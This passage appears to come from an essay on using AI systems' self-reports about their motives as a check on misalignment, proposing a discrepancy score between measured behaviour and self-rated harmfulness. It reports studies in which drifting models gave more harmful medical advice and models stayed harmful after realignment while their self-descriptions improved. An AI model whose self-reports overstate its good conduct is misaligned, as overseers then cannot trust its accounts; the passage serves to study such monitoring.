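Asking an AI system about its motives takes almost no effort, and an admission justifies a much more laborious investigation unless false alarms are common. A self-report may also describe a behaviour that no tester had thought of, which testers can then check for.

Specific questions are probably better than general ones. "Would you accept this extra access?" may reveal a change that "Are you aligned?" does not. Kaplan rejects asking a model about itself, but some of his test questions come close to doing so. When a chatbot could not perform an action, he asked what it would do, and those tests detected drift of up to 43 points when the model answered without reasoning first. The model's harmful medical advice, which is a measure of conduct rather than self-description, increased along with the drift.

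Developers could also use the discrepancy score from research on patients, by subtracting the change in a system's measured behaviour from the change in its self-rating. In Vaugrante and colleagues' study, the two smaller models often stayed harmful after realignment even though their self-ratings of harmfulness had dropped. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but a clearly negative score would have been a warning that the models' self-descriptions had improved more than their behaviour.

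Calculating the score requires measuring behaviour, but self-reports are still useful because developers can measure behaviour in only some situations. They can use the score to estimate how far to trust the system's answers about the rest, though they should extend that trust only to similar situations. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behaviour, the improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.
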